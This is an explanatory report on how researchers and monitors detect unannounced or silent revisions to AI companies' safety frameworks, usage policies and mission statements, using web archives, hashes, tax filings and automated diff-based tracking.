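# Detecting silent changes in AI companies' published safety policies

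## What the companies published and what counts as a silent change

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they will keep those models from causing severe harm. A company might promise to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to hold back a release until certain protections are in place. The company wrote these promises itself and can rewrite them. Some rewrites come with a blog post or a list of changes, some with an incomplete list, and some with no notice. A few researchers, non-profits and journalists therefore keep old copies of the documents and compare them with the new ones, to find out what changed and whether the company told anyone.

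### The Seoul pledge

The most widely shared set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute.

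Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit in the series, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The pledge required each framework to set out the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

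The pledge allows for changes to the frameworks. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy from a database of AI laws and policies, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. When they do, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates."

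A company does not break the revision clause merely by loosening its framework. Doing so without telling the public puts it in a weaker position, though how much weaker depends on what "public updates" means. On a generous reading, putting the new version online is enough. The phrase "including their reasons" suggests that more is required, since a company can hardly give reasons for a change it has not mentioned. But the pledge does not define an update, require a format or provide for anyone to check. The clause also covers only the eight numbered paragraphs on risk, accountability and transparency. It does not cover a separate list of good practices in the same text, which includes public reporting of appropriate and inappropriate uses of a model.

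*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that went on to publish frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Magic and NVIDIA were not among the original sixteen signatories. The UK government's web page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a log entry for 7 February 2025 about additional organisations but does not name them there. METR counts four latecomers, and comparing the original list with a later one in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies them as 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. Of the eight signatories without a framework in METR's count, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs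 on its devices.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, dates every public version of the twelve frameworks. Three predate the pledge: Anthropic's appeared in September 2023, OpenAI's (as a "beta") in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's four days before the Seoul announcement. Six more appeared between 3 and 11 February 2025, as the Paris deadline fell due. Much of what the companies published to meet the pledge was provisional by their own description. xAI's was a draft, and Meta and Cohere described theirs as first versions that they expected to update.

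### Three kinds of document, all easy to change

Watchdogs follow usage policies and commitment pages as well as the frameworks. Usage policies are a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models, and companies change these too. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker that covers 59 AI platforms, lists a revision of Anthropic's usage policy with an effective date of 12 November 2026. Commitment pages are web pages on which a company lists promises it has made, often to governments. The Seoul pledge is one source of such promises, and the UK government presented it as building on earlier ones, including voluntary commitments in the United States and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

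Companies publish all three kinds on their own websites. A company can replace a file or edit a paragraph in minutes, and the earlier wording then disappears from the site unless the company keeps it there. Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced with a different text under the same web address or version label, so two people who downloaded the same framework a few weeks apart could have different documents with the same name.

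Most of the companies also reserve the right to revise in the document itself. METR found a passage about updating in all twelve frameworks. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document", and Naver's is to be "continuously updated". The passages differ more on whether the public will hear about it. Anthropic's, in the version in force in late 2025, contains a promise to post the new text before any change takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. Microsoft undertook to make updates public when it adopted them, "where appropriate". xAI wrote that it intended to publish updates. (Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since added duties of their own.)

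Some companies revise their policies often. METR's *Published company policies*, a later edition of its index, includes nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from September 2023 and five from 2026. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one labelled version when Zhu collected the files.

### Material, silent, unannounced

Comparing two versions of a policy shows every difference, including punctuation. To find the differences that matter, an outsider needs a unit to track between versions and a test to apply to it.

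The unit of analysis is the commitment, a statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu also counts plain descriptions of practice, such as "we test every model before release", because they read as standing promises in a policy document. Definitions, background on the risks and reports of tests already done are not commitments.

A change is material if it alters what a commitment requires. It can do so by changing the commitment's scope, trigger or strength, the person or body responsible, how much the company will disclose, or the consequence that follows from a result. Tightening a rule is as material as loosening it. Finding these changes requires close reading, because much of the force of these documents depends on small words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve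 frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development.

A silent change is a material change that a reader could not learn about from the company's own account of the revision, whether in a changelog, version history, marked-up copy or announcement. An unannounced edit, by contrast, is a change of any size to a published text without public notice of the revision.

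The examples below are invented and all concern one imaginary developer that issued a new version of its framework with a changelog.

| Old wording | New wording | Changelog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will test each new model for cyber risk before release." | "Before release, we will test each new model for cyber risk." | No entry | Not material |
| "We will pause training if a model crosses the threshold." | "We may pause training if a model crosses the threshold." | "Minor edits for clarity" | Material and silent |
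| "We test for severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber risks." | "We test for severe risks, including biological and cyber risks." | No entry | Material and silent |
| "Outside experts will review our tests every six months." | "Outside experts will review our tests every twelve months." | "Outside reviews will now take place once a year instead of twice." | Material and announced |
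| "Outside experts will review our tests every six months." | "Outside experts will review our tests every twelve months." | "Added a new section on cyber security" | Material and silent |

The reworded sentence at the top has the same force as before, so its omission from the changelog does not matter. In the pause example, changing a single word turns an obligation into an option. The deletion of chemical risks is harder to classify. A list that follows "including" guarantees that the company will cover each item it names, so the deletion removes that guarantee for chemical risks, though someone could argue that "severe risks" still covers them. If the old sentence had said "for example" instead, Zhu's rules would treat the list as illustration and the deletion as immaterial.

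The two review examples contain the same loosened rule and differ only in their changelogs. To tell whether a change was silent, a reviewer therefore needs the old text, the new text and the company's own published account of the change. A change is still silent if an employee explains it only on a personal social media account, because someone who relied on what the company published would have missed it.

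In each invented case, the developer announced the new version it published, so none is an unannounced edit. Real unannounced edits are often trivial. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its framework file with one that corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and in June OpenAI replaced its April file with one that differed in its dashes and commas. Of the nine replaced files, only Meta's contained differences that Zhu judged material. A silent change can appear even in a revision that the company promoted with a long blog post. A change is both silent and unannounced when a company alters a requirement without indicating that it edited the text.

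### Degrees of silence

Suppose the imaginary developer's changelog had read "Updated the schedule for outside reviews". That would be a partial disclosure, because readers would learn that the schedule had changed but not that reviews had become half as frequent. A diligent reader would know where to look, but a hurried one might assume that reviews had become more frequent or moved to a different month.

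Microsoft's February 2025 framework promised a discussion every six months on how the framework might need to improve. The 2026 version changed the interval to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason for the change but not whether the interval became longer or shorter. Zhu classes such changes as partially announced, between announced and silent, and places about a third of all the material changes that came with a company account in this group. Whether to call them silent is a judgement, and any figure for how much companies leave out depends on it.

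Companies can also give notice too late or fail to notify users directly. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary look at how large internet platforms disclose policy changes, describes updates that come with minimal notice, last-minute notice or no direct notice to users. A change is not silent in the sense used here if the company publishes a full and accurate changelog a month after the new rules take effect, but that changelog is little use to anyone who wanted to object beforehand.

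Silence in any of these degrees describes what a reader could learn from the published record. It is not evidence that somebody meant to hide something, and Zhu makes no claim about motive. A changelog can omit a change for ordinary reasons. Its writers tend to record the changes they set out to make, and a restructured document can lose a sentence that no one decided to delete. A commitment may also have moved to a companion document that the changelog does not mention. Concealment would produce the same gap, and distinguishing it from an ordinary omission takes evidence from inside the company.

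### Why the old wording matters

A silent change has the same effect on an outsider whether or not it was innocent. Two years later, an auditor of the imaginary developer reads the current framework, which requires outside experts to review the tests every twelve months. The auditor confirms that one review took place in the past year and records that the company kept its word. The company would have failed under the rule it first published, which promised two reviews a year. The auditor made no mistake and nobody lied, but the audit missed the original promise. Zhu writes that an auditor who relies on the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline."

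The same problem makes it hard to judge the companies fairly. Frameworks ought to change as researchers learn more, and the Seoul pledge allows for it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. A company that had good reasons for an edit then gets no credit for them.

The opposite error is to hold a company to words it has since replaced. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has issued five versions since. Anyone who cites a framework has to say which version they read. Accuracy matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

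## Archived copies: recovering and dating old versions

Naming the version you read helps only if other people can still find it. Sometimes the company still supplies it, as Anthropic did with the first edition of its policy when Zhu collected the frameworks in 2026. When a company has replaced or removed the old text, outsiders turn to public web archives, copies individuals saved, documents the company filed with a government, and collections researchers have already assembled.

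### Finding the old text

The largest public web archive is the Wayback Machine, which the non-profit Internet Archive has run for decades. Its crawlers, programs that visit web addresses and save what they find, have captured more than a trillion pages, according to the Internet Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026).

To find an old policy, a researcher enters the web address where the company published it into the Wayback Machine, which shows a calendar of captures, each with a date and time. Opening a capture displays the page roughly as the crawler received it. Many safety frameworks are PDF files, which the crawler may have saved weeks before or after the page that links to them, so the researcher also has to open the linked file and check its own capture timestamp. If the company has moved the policy, the old announcement post often still links to the previous address.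 The researcher then extracts the text of both versions and runs a diff, which marks what the company added, removed or altered.

Companies also use archived copies as evidence. In 2018, Google used the Wayback Machine's copy of its homepage to rebut Donald Trump's complaint that the company had not featured his State of the Union speech there. The research blog beSpacific quotes this account from a Nieman Lab article.

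Individuals can fill some of the gaps by saving pages that no crawler reached. When rumours spread that VICE would stop publishing on its website, freelancers posted instructions for saving their articles as PDFs, as Nieman Reports' *Saving the First Draft of History* recounts, and the Wayback Machine's staff ran extra crawls of the site. The date of a privately saved PDF usually depends on the word of the person who saved it. Someone who expects a policy to change can avoid that problem by asking the Wayback Machine to capture the page immediately.

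### Dating an edit

A capture records what a page contained at one moment, so dating an edit requires one capture from before it and one from after. Suppose the imaginary developer from the earlier examples keeps its framework on a single web page, which the Wayback Machine captured four times one spring.

| Capture | Wording of the pause rule |
|---|---|
| 2 March | "We will pause training if a model crosses the threshold." |
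| 9 March | "We will pause training if a model crosses the threshold." |
| 30 March | "We may pause training if a model crosses the threshold." |
| 6 April | "We may pause training if a model crosses the threshold." |

The firm wording was online on 9 March and the loose wording on 30 March, so the developer made the edit at some point in those 21 days. Researchers call such a pair of dates a bracket. The captures of 2 March and 6 April fall outside the bracket and do not narrow it.

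If the developer released a model on 20 March, a three-week gap between captures means the archive cannot show whether the company was required to pause or merely allowed to when it made that decision. Suppose a journalist then produces a PDF of the page, saved on 17 March, with the firm wording. That narrows the bracket to 13 days, if the journalist has the date right. But the new page might carry the line "Last updated 12 March", which conflicts with the journalist's copy. The developer may have approved the text on 12 March and posted it a week later, or the journalist may misremember the date. A capture from the days in between would decide the matter.

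A bracket also relies on the text having changed only once. If the developer had loosened the rule on 11 March and restored it on 28 March, every capture would contain the firm wording and the archive would show no sign of either change.

### Why captures are missing

How precisely archived copies can date an edit depends on how often crawlers visit the page, which can change sharply. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown"*, found that captures of 100 news homepages fell by 87% during 2025. The counts, which Gizmodo reprinted, dropped from 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May to 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October. That is roughly 89 captures per site per day before the decline and 11 after.

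Captures of some sites fell much more than average. The Kyiv Post went from 85 captures a day to one, with none on 52 days, according to the same Nieman Lab article. One of those 52 days was 7 September, when Russia launched its largest aerial attack on Ukraine since 2022. With 85 evenly spread captures a day, a researcher could date a change to the homepage to within about 17 minutes. With one a day, the researcher could date it only to within a day, and each missing day would add another day to that range.

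The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reported that Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said the fault had affected crawls of homepages but not of individual pages, and that his team had fixed it. Graham also told reporters that the Archive had not yet built some indexes, so part of the drop may be captures that exist but that visitors could not yet look up. A policy page is more like an individual article than a homepage, so the fault may not have affected AI companies' documents. Nieman Lab's count covers only news sites.

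Web archives also miss some pages entirely. *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all other web archives* (2025), by the web-archiving research group WS-DL, examined news stories that four Arabic and English outlets published between 1999 and 2022 and found that 45% of them were not in any archive. For stories published from 2013 onwards, the figure was 21%. A framework from a well-known AI company probably draws more attention than an average news story, but a minor revision to a lesser-known company's usage policy may not.

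Website owners can also keep crawlers out. In 2026, 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking the crawler that the Internet Archive commonly uses, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, so a copy can exist that ordinary readers cannot easily reach. Lozo (2026) explains in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that the publishers want to stop AI developers from training models on archived articles. No AI developer is among the blockers named in these reports, but an AI company could restrict archiving of its policy pages in the same way, and outsiders would then have to rely on private copies.

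An archived copy can be incomplete even when the site allows crawlers. If a site loads its policy text with a script after the page opens, or puts it behind a tab or a login, the capture may contain the menus and footer but none of the rules. A capture without the policy text is therefore poor evidence that the company had taken the text down.

### What a hash adds

Researchers use a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to show that it is the same file they analysed. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and changing a single comma produces an entirely different code. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

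A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If Zhu publishes a hash for OpenAI's April 2025 framework and a reader computes the same hash from their own PDF, the reader has the file that Zhu compared. The hash doesn't show where the file came from. Anyone could write a false policy under a developer's logo and publish it with its hash, and the hash would match even though the developer never published the text.

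An independent archive can help show that a critic's copy of a policy came from the company. The Internet Archive fetches files from the company's web address at a recorded time, and neither the company nor the critic controls that record. If the archived file has the same hash as the critic's file, the critic used a text that the company's server delivered on that date. Some doubt remains, because a server can send different pages to different visitors and the record's reliability depends on the Archive's care.

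Conversely, a changed hash doesn't always mean that the policy changed. ConductAtlas (2026) captured the web page of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a companion to its main framework, on 5 September 2026 and again two days later. The two hashes are completely different, but the differences the tracker described were in the links to other OpenAI articles around the policy and in a tag for a video player. A hash of a whole web page changes whenever anything on the page does, so a researcher has to compare the text to find out what changed.

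### The framework corpus

Zhu's study uses the most complete collection of old frameworks. The collection follows a 2021 project outside AI, in which Amos and colleagues gathered more than a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive. Zhu's collection is far smaller but also includes each company's own account of every revision.

For each company, Zhu first listed versions from primary sources, starting with framework pages and version histories, then announcement posts, then the Internet Archive's capture histories. Zhu could use indexes maintained by other people, such as METR's list of company policies, to find versions to look for, but never as the only evidence that a version existed. Zhu also did not infer versions from gaps in the numbering, because companies skip numbers and number their internal drafts. The collection therefore contains no version 1.0 for Meta, whose earliest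 framework is labeled 1.1.

Zhu kept each file as the company published it, with a plain-text extraction, a SHA-256 hash and a note of its source. As a check, Zhu looked up the nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted with page references, and all nine matched.

The resulting list has 52 documents, of which 43 are framework files and 9 are companion documents. The framework files comprise 31 labelled versions, 9 replacement files that reused an existing label, and 3 Korean-language texts of Naver's framework. The companion documents let Zhu tell whether a company had moved a commitment or dropped it.

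Thirty-five of the files came from the companies and fourteen from the Internet Archive. Judging by the totals, the thirty-five include the one file Zhu says came from a gated portal. Three known versions could not be found, all of them earlier editions of a companion document that Anthropic had withdrawn from its portal, so the collection has a text for every framework version on Zhu's list.

Zhu describes the collection as containing every public version, but it is better read as containing every version that left a trace. A company could have posted a file and replaced it a day later under the same name, before any crawler arrived, leaving no capture and no gap in the numbering.

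### Same label, different text

Companies replaced nine files without changing the label, which shows why archived copies matter. The dates below are Zhu's dates for the replacement files.

| Company and label | Replacement file | What differed | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Newer models in the scores used to justify a testing trigger | No |
| Anthropic, 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | A link to version 1.0 in the changelog | No |
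| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname | No |
| Microsoft, 1 | 26 February 2025 | Garbled words repaired, such as "lor" for "low or" | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | A new page recording a corrected link | No |
| Meta, 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | The framework's scope and its rule on withholding a model | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | A line missing from the table of contents | No |
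| OpenAI, 2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation, and a passage the April file had doubled | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" gone from a list of organisations | No |

Zhu's main text refers to two material replacements, but the detailed list puts both material differences in Meta's file. In the first, Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework covered only models that surpassed the best in existence, and no longer those that equalled it. A company trying to catch up with its rivals could then build a model as capable as theirs without its own rules applying. In the second, Meta changed the trigger for withholding a model from release from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario", which is a separate term in its framework.

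Anyone who cited "Meta's framework, version 1.1" in 2025 could have meant either of two sets of rules. Meta published the original on 3 February, and the replacement file dates from 28 March. From those dates alone, the edit could have happened at any time in the nearly eight weeks between them.

Some of the other verdicts are debatable. Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of a "net new" risk, which turned a complete list into a set of examples, and Zhu judged that immaterial. xAI's framework had named "AISI" (the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute) among the organisations that xAI worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Deleting the name does not change what xAI promised to do, but a reader reassured by a government institute's involvement would want to know that the company no longer claimed it.

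Few of these edits would have come to light without the Internet Archive, because the companies' own sites had only the later texts. The nine replacements displaced eight original files, since Google DeepMind replaced the same file twice. Seven of those eight reached Zhu's collection through the Wayback Machine. Google DeepMind partly disclosed the changes in its 28 March file, which has an added page dating the link correction to 21 March.

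### Tax returns as an archive: OpenAI's mission statement

Governments sometimes keep copies of a company's statements because the law requires the company to file them. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and most US non-profits must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The form, which the IRS makes public, asks the organisation to describe its mission. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of non-profit tax records, collects OpenAI's returns for every year from 2016 to 2024, and OpenAI cannot withdraw these copies when it rewrites its website.

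In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, copied the mission from each of OpenAI's tax returns into a version-control system, which programmers use to track edits to code. He backdated the entries so that each year's changes would appear as a diff. The 2016 return gave the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and mentioned helping the world to build safe AI. In the 2018 return, OpenAI dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans. In the 2021 return, the goal changed from helping the world build safe AI to OpenAI developing it itself. The word "safely" first appeared in the 2022 return, where OpenAI described its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

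The next change was much larger. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed on 13 November 2024, still contained the long version of the mission with "safely". The return for 2024, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gives the mission in a single sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI had cut "safely", the language about being free from a need for financial return, and the goal of responsibly deploying safe AI. "Safely" still appears elsewhere in that return, where OpenAI describes why it set up its safety and security committee.

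The two signatures date the change to within about a year, and the public took another three months to notice. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, found the deletion while reviewing the new return, which he says became public in November 2025. He wrote that it had "largely gone unreported" outside specialist outlets. Willison's diffs appeared on 13 February 2026, and The Week reprinted Ebrahim's article two days later as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Catherina Gioino, 2026), published by Fortune on 23 February, wrongly states that every earlier return contained "safely", and its own list of wordings contains five changes, not six. Both errors are easy to correct because the returns are public.

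Ebrahim reads the edit as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, and notes that it coincided with the company's restructuring into a more conventional business. He also argues that the boards are harder to hold accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. Neither his article nor Gioino's quotes a reply from OpenAI to the 2026 reports. Gioino quotes the company as having "rephrased" its mission to serve the same goal, but those words come from OpenAI's (2024) post about its corporate structure, dated 27 December 2024, almost eleven months before Altman signed the new return. The post describes a rephrasing from 2019.

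If that post is right that OpenAI adopted the short mission in 2019, the company gave the public one mission and the IRS a longer one for about five years, until the two matched in the 2024 return. The return would then show only when the wording of the filing changed, and the company's view of its purpose may have shifted much earlier or not at all. This account doesn't explain why OpenAI added "safely" to the longer version in the 2022 return, three years after it had supposedly settled on the short one. OpenAI's current page, *Our structure*, presents the short sentence as its mission since its founding in 2015, although the 2024 post quotes a different original goal.

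A tax return is stronger evidence than a web capture in that an officer signs it under penalty of perjury, but it is weaker in most other respects. A return comes once a year, many months after the year it covers, and preserves only the information the form requires. OpenAI's 2023 return mentions its Preparedness Framework once, in a list of the year's achievements, and includes none of the framework's text.

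## Automated monitors: comparing policy pages every day

A monitor is a program that fetches the same pages on a schedule and stores a new version whenever the text changes. For someone who knows in advance which pages matter, it can date edits more precisely than tax returns or public web archives. A tax return can date an edit to within a year, and an archive to within the gap between its crawls. A monitor that visits twice a day can place an edit within about twelve hours.

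### From a web page to a recorded change

Someone first has to list the addresses of the pages to monitor. For the imaginary developer in the earlier examples, the list might contain its framework, usage policy and commitments page. The monitor requests each address at fixed times, much as a browser would. If a site loads its text with scripts, the monitor may have to open the page in a real browser and wait for the scripts to finish before saving it.

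Besides the policy, the saved page contains menus, a cookie notice, a footer and perhaps a list of recent news. The monitor extracts the policy by keeping only the block of the page that contains it. It then strips noise, which is anything in that block that changes when the policy has not. For example, a line reading "Updated 3 days ago" is noise because it will read "Updated 4 days ago" tomorrow.

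Next the monitor compares the cleaned text with the last version it stored. On most days the two match, and it only logs the check. According to ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified*, the company creates a new version only when a document has changed. Suppose two consecutive versions are dated 27 August and 2 September. If the logs show that every daily check in between succeeded, the edit happened within about a day of 2 September, rather than at any point in the six days.

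When the texts differ, the monitor stores the new version with its capture time and usually a hash, and produces a diff. A person or a language model reads the diff and decides whether the change matters.

Extraction mistakes cause two kinds of error. A false positive is a logged change that never happened to the policy, usually because the monitor kept too much of the page. A false negative is a real change that the monitor missed, often because it threw too much away. False positives waste readers' time, but false negatives are harder to catch because nobody receives an alert about them. For example, a programmer could stop false alarms from "Updated 3 days ago" by deleting every number before the word "days", but the monitor would then also miss a developer changing a promise to review test results "within 30 days" to "within 90 days".

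### One edit, compared by line and by word

A diff program can compare texts in units of any size, and the choice affects what it reports. Suppose a developer's framework has two lines, "We will test each model for cyber risk before release" and "The safety board will review the results within 30 days." The developer changes only the second, to "The safety board may review the results within 90 days."

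| Unit compared | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Line | "The safety board will review the results within 30 days." | "The safety board may review the results within 90 days." |
| Word | "will", "30" | "may", "90" |

Whether it compares lines or words, the program looks for the longest series of them that appears in both texts in the same order, and treats everything else as removed or added. When it compares lines, only the first line matches, so it reports the whole second line as removed and a new one as added. When it compares words, eight of the ten words in the second line match ("The safety board … review the results within … days"), so it reports only two words as removed and two as added.

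The line comparison shows the whole rule, but the reader has to find the differences. In a long paragraph, a reader can easily spot the new number and miss "may", the bigger change. The word comparison marks both edits.

Word comparison also works better than line comparison on PDF files. Text extracted from a PDF usually keeps the printed line breaks, so adding three words near the top of a paragraph pushes words from the end of each line onto the next, and a line comparison would mark most of the paragraph as changed. But when a company rewrites a paragraph completely, a word comparison still matches stray words like "the" and "model", leaving scattered fragments that are harder to read than the two paragraphs side by side.

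Neither method recognises when a passage has only moved, so the program reports a deletion and an addition. In its history of Anthropic's privacy policy, ConductAtlas describes a sentence as "removed from its previous location and then reinserted in the document header", a change with no effect on anyone's rights.

Totals of "changes" therefore mean little unless the monitor explains what it counted. The invented edit could be counted as one changed line, one changed sentence or two changed words. ConductAtlas has written that OpenAI changed its privacy policy "5 times in 4 days", while the headline of its article from June 2026 gives four changes in one week. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither shows how much of the policy changed.

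### Open Terms Archive

Open Terms Archive makes free, open-source monitoring software that anyone can run on their own server to track a collection of documents, such as the terms of dating services in Europe. Researchers can search the public collections together, and because the collections use the same label for each type of document, they can compare two companies' privacy policies even if the titles differ.

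For each document, a contributor writes a declaration, a short file with the service's name, the type of document, the address to fetch and the part of the page to keep. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* gives the example of the project's own privacy policy, whose declaration contains the policy's address and an instruction to keep only the block labelled "textcontent". Contributors can also add instructions to remove leftovers such as advertisements, and write small programs to filter out parts that change constantly, such as tracking codes inside links.

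For each document, the software keeps a snapshot, which is the original file as the server delivered it, and a version, which is the policy text extracted from that file. Keeping both lets contributors repair mistakes later. Suppose the imaginary developer redesigns its website on 1 May and the policy moves to a block with a different label. The declaration then points to the wrong part of the page, and the software stops recording the policy. On 9 May the developer loosens its rule on outside reviews. A volunteer notices the fault on 20 May, corrects the declaration and runs the extraction again on the stored snapshots. The history now shows the 9 May edit under its proper date. If the software had kept only the extracted text, the history would have a gap from 1 to 20 May.

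Extracting again can't recover anything that the snapshot lacks, such as text that had not yet loaded when the software saved the page.

Open Terms Archive also lets a collection import older copies from sources such as the Internet Archive. The collection can then cover dates before it started, but it will have the same gaps as the source archive for that period.

### The collection on generative AI

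A University of Bremen laboratory that studies how platforms govern their users runs a collection of documents from companies that offer generative AI. According to Open Terms Archive, the collection has tracked 56 documents from 12 services since 11 November 2025, fetching them twice a day from a server in Bremen. Its stated purpose is to help people analyse how AI providers "regulate the use of their products", which fits usage policies and terms of service better than safety frameworks. It covers the English texts that apply in the European Union, so it would miss a change made only to the text shown to Americans.

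Students at the law clinic of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, set up an earlier, wider collection to research whether AI services were keeping pace with draft laws, and volunteers later took it over. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* page lists 48 services and 141 documents, with tracking from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025. The two collections overlapped for about three weeks. For services outside the Bremen twelve, neither collection has records after 1 December 2025.

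Most of the published findings concern users' data and the rules for customers, and none of the examples here is about a safety framework. The Bremen laboratory's Platform Governance Archive, led by Christian Katzenbach, has issued briefings on Mistral AI's renaming of its assistant, on Anthropic's privacy policy, and on DeepSeek making developers responsible for their users' compliance. Before the Bremen collection began, Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, used Open Terms Archive to describe how Anthropic reversed its default on training with users' conversations. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, used a year of tracked updates to argue that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training.

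People wrote Wheeler's and Naidu's pieces, whereas Terms Watch, an outside project, publishes AI-generated summaries of the changes in some of the collections. AI summaries are faster and cheaper to produce, but a language model given a noisy diff may mistake the noise for a meaningful change, as happened at ConductAtlas.

### False changes at ConductAtlas

ConductAtlas fetches policy documents daily and sells alerts and analysis to companies that depend on those documents. Its records of one OpenAI document contain a long run of false positives.

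OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The announcement is a short web page, and the framework is a separate PDF of about twenty pages, with chapters on assessing risks, protecting OpenAI's models and changing the framework. ConductAtlas logged at least ten changes to the announcement page between 6 July and 10 September 2026. Its records list that page as their source, and the text it compared is eight sentences long.

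| Date logged | What differed |
|---|---|
| 6 July | The title line had gone and "Loading..." had appeared |
| 10 July | Nothing in the text (record later withdrawn) |
| 12 July | The title had gone and a loading indicator had appeared |
| 21 July | A newer article in the "Keep reading" list |
| 11 August | A newer article in the "Keep reading" list |
| 27 August | A newly listed article about a security incident |
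| 2 September | A newer article in the list of featured posts |
| 5 September | Nothing in the text (record later withdrawn) |
| 9 September | The title had gone |
| 10 September | The loading indicator had gone and the title had a new format |

None of the ten changes involved the policy. OpenAI's website displays links to its latest posts under each announcement, so the page changed whenever OpenAI published something new on a related subject. The title and the loading indicator came and went, probably because the monitor sometimes saved the page before a script had finished. ConductAtlas says that when a hash changes, it compares the text to confirm that the difference is more than "a dynamically generated element unrelated to policy content", but this check failed repeatedly here.

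A reader could have guessed the cause from the other entries. ConductAtlas recorded two more changes on 10 September, to OpenAI's reports on testing GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and in both the title had also changed format. When several pages on one site change in the same way on the same day, the usual cause is a change to the site's template or the monitor's software.

The written summaries added to the problem by describing the links as part of the policy. ConductAtlas (2026) described the article swapped on 21 July as a change to "the document's reference section", and wrote of the 11 August change that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece". Someone who read only the second summary might think OpenAI had rewritten its framework to put cyber security first. The full diff, which ConductAtlas also published, makes the mistake obvious.

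ConductAtlas did give at least nine of the ten records its lowest severity rating. On 10 September, however, it told readers that the framework's substantive content "remains unchanged". That claim went too far, because ConductAtlas had compared two copies of an eight-sentence announcement, which could have stayed the same even if OpenAI had replaced the framework PDF.

On 7 October 2026 ConductAtlas replaced its text extractor, and the next day it withdrew its records of 10 July and 5 September. In both notices, ConductAtlas attributes the difference to its own extractor and says the two captures contain the same text when processed with the new one. The withdrawn records had described "page furniture" such as titles, navigation and lists of related articles. The same reasoning applies to the other eight records.

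The two notices are corrections 1081 and 1102. If ConductAtlas numbers its corrections in sequence from one, it had logged more than 1,100 by then, though that total includes revised ratings and analysis as well as withdrawals. So many corrections would be embarrassing for a monitor, but they would also be a reason to trust it more than one that never admits a mistake. ConductAtlas could make them only because it had kept the raw pages, a safeguard Open Terms Archive also uses.

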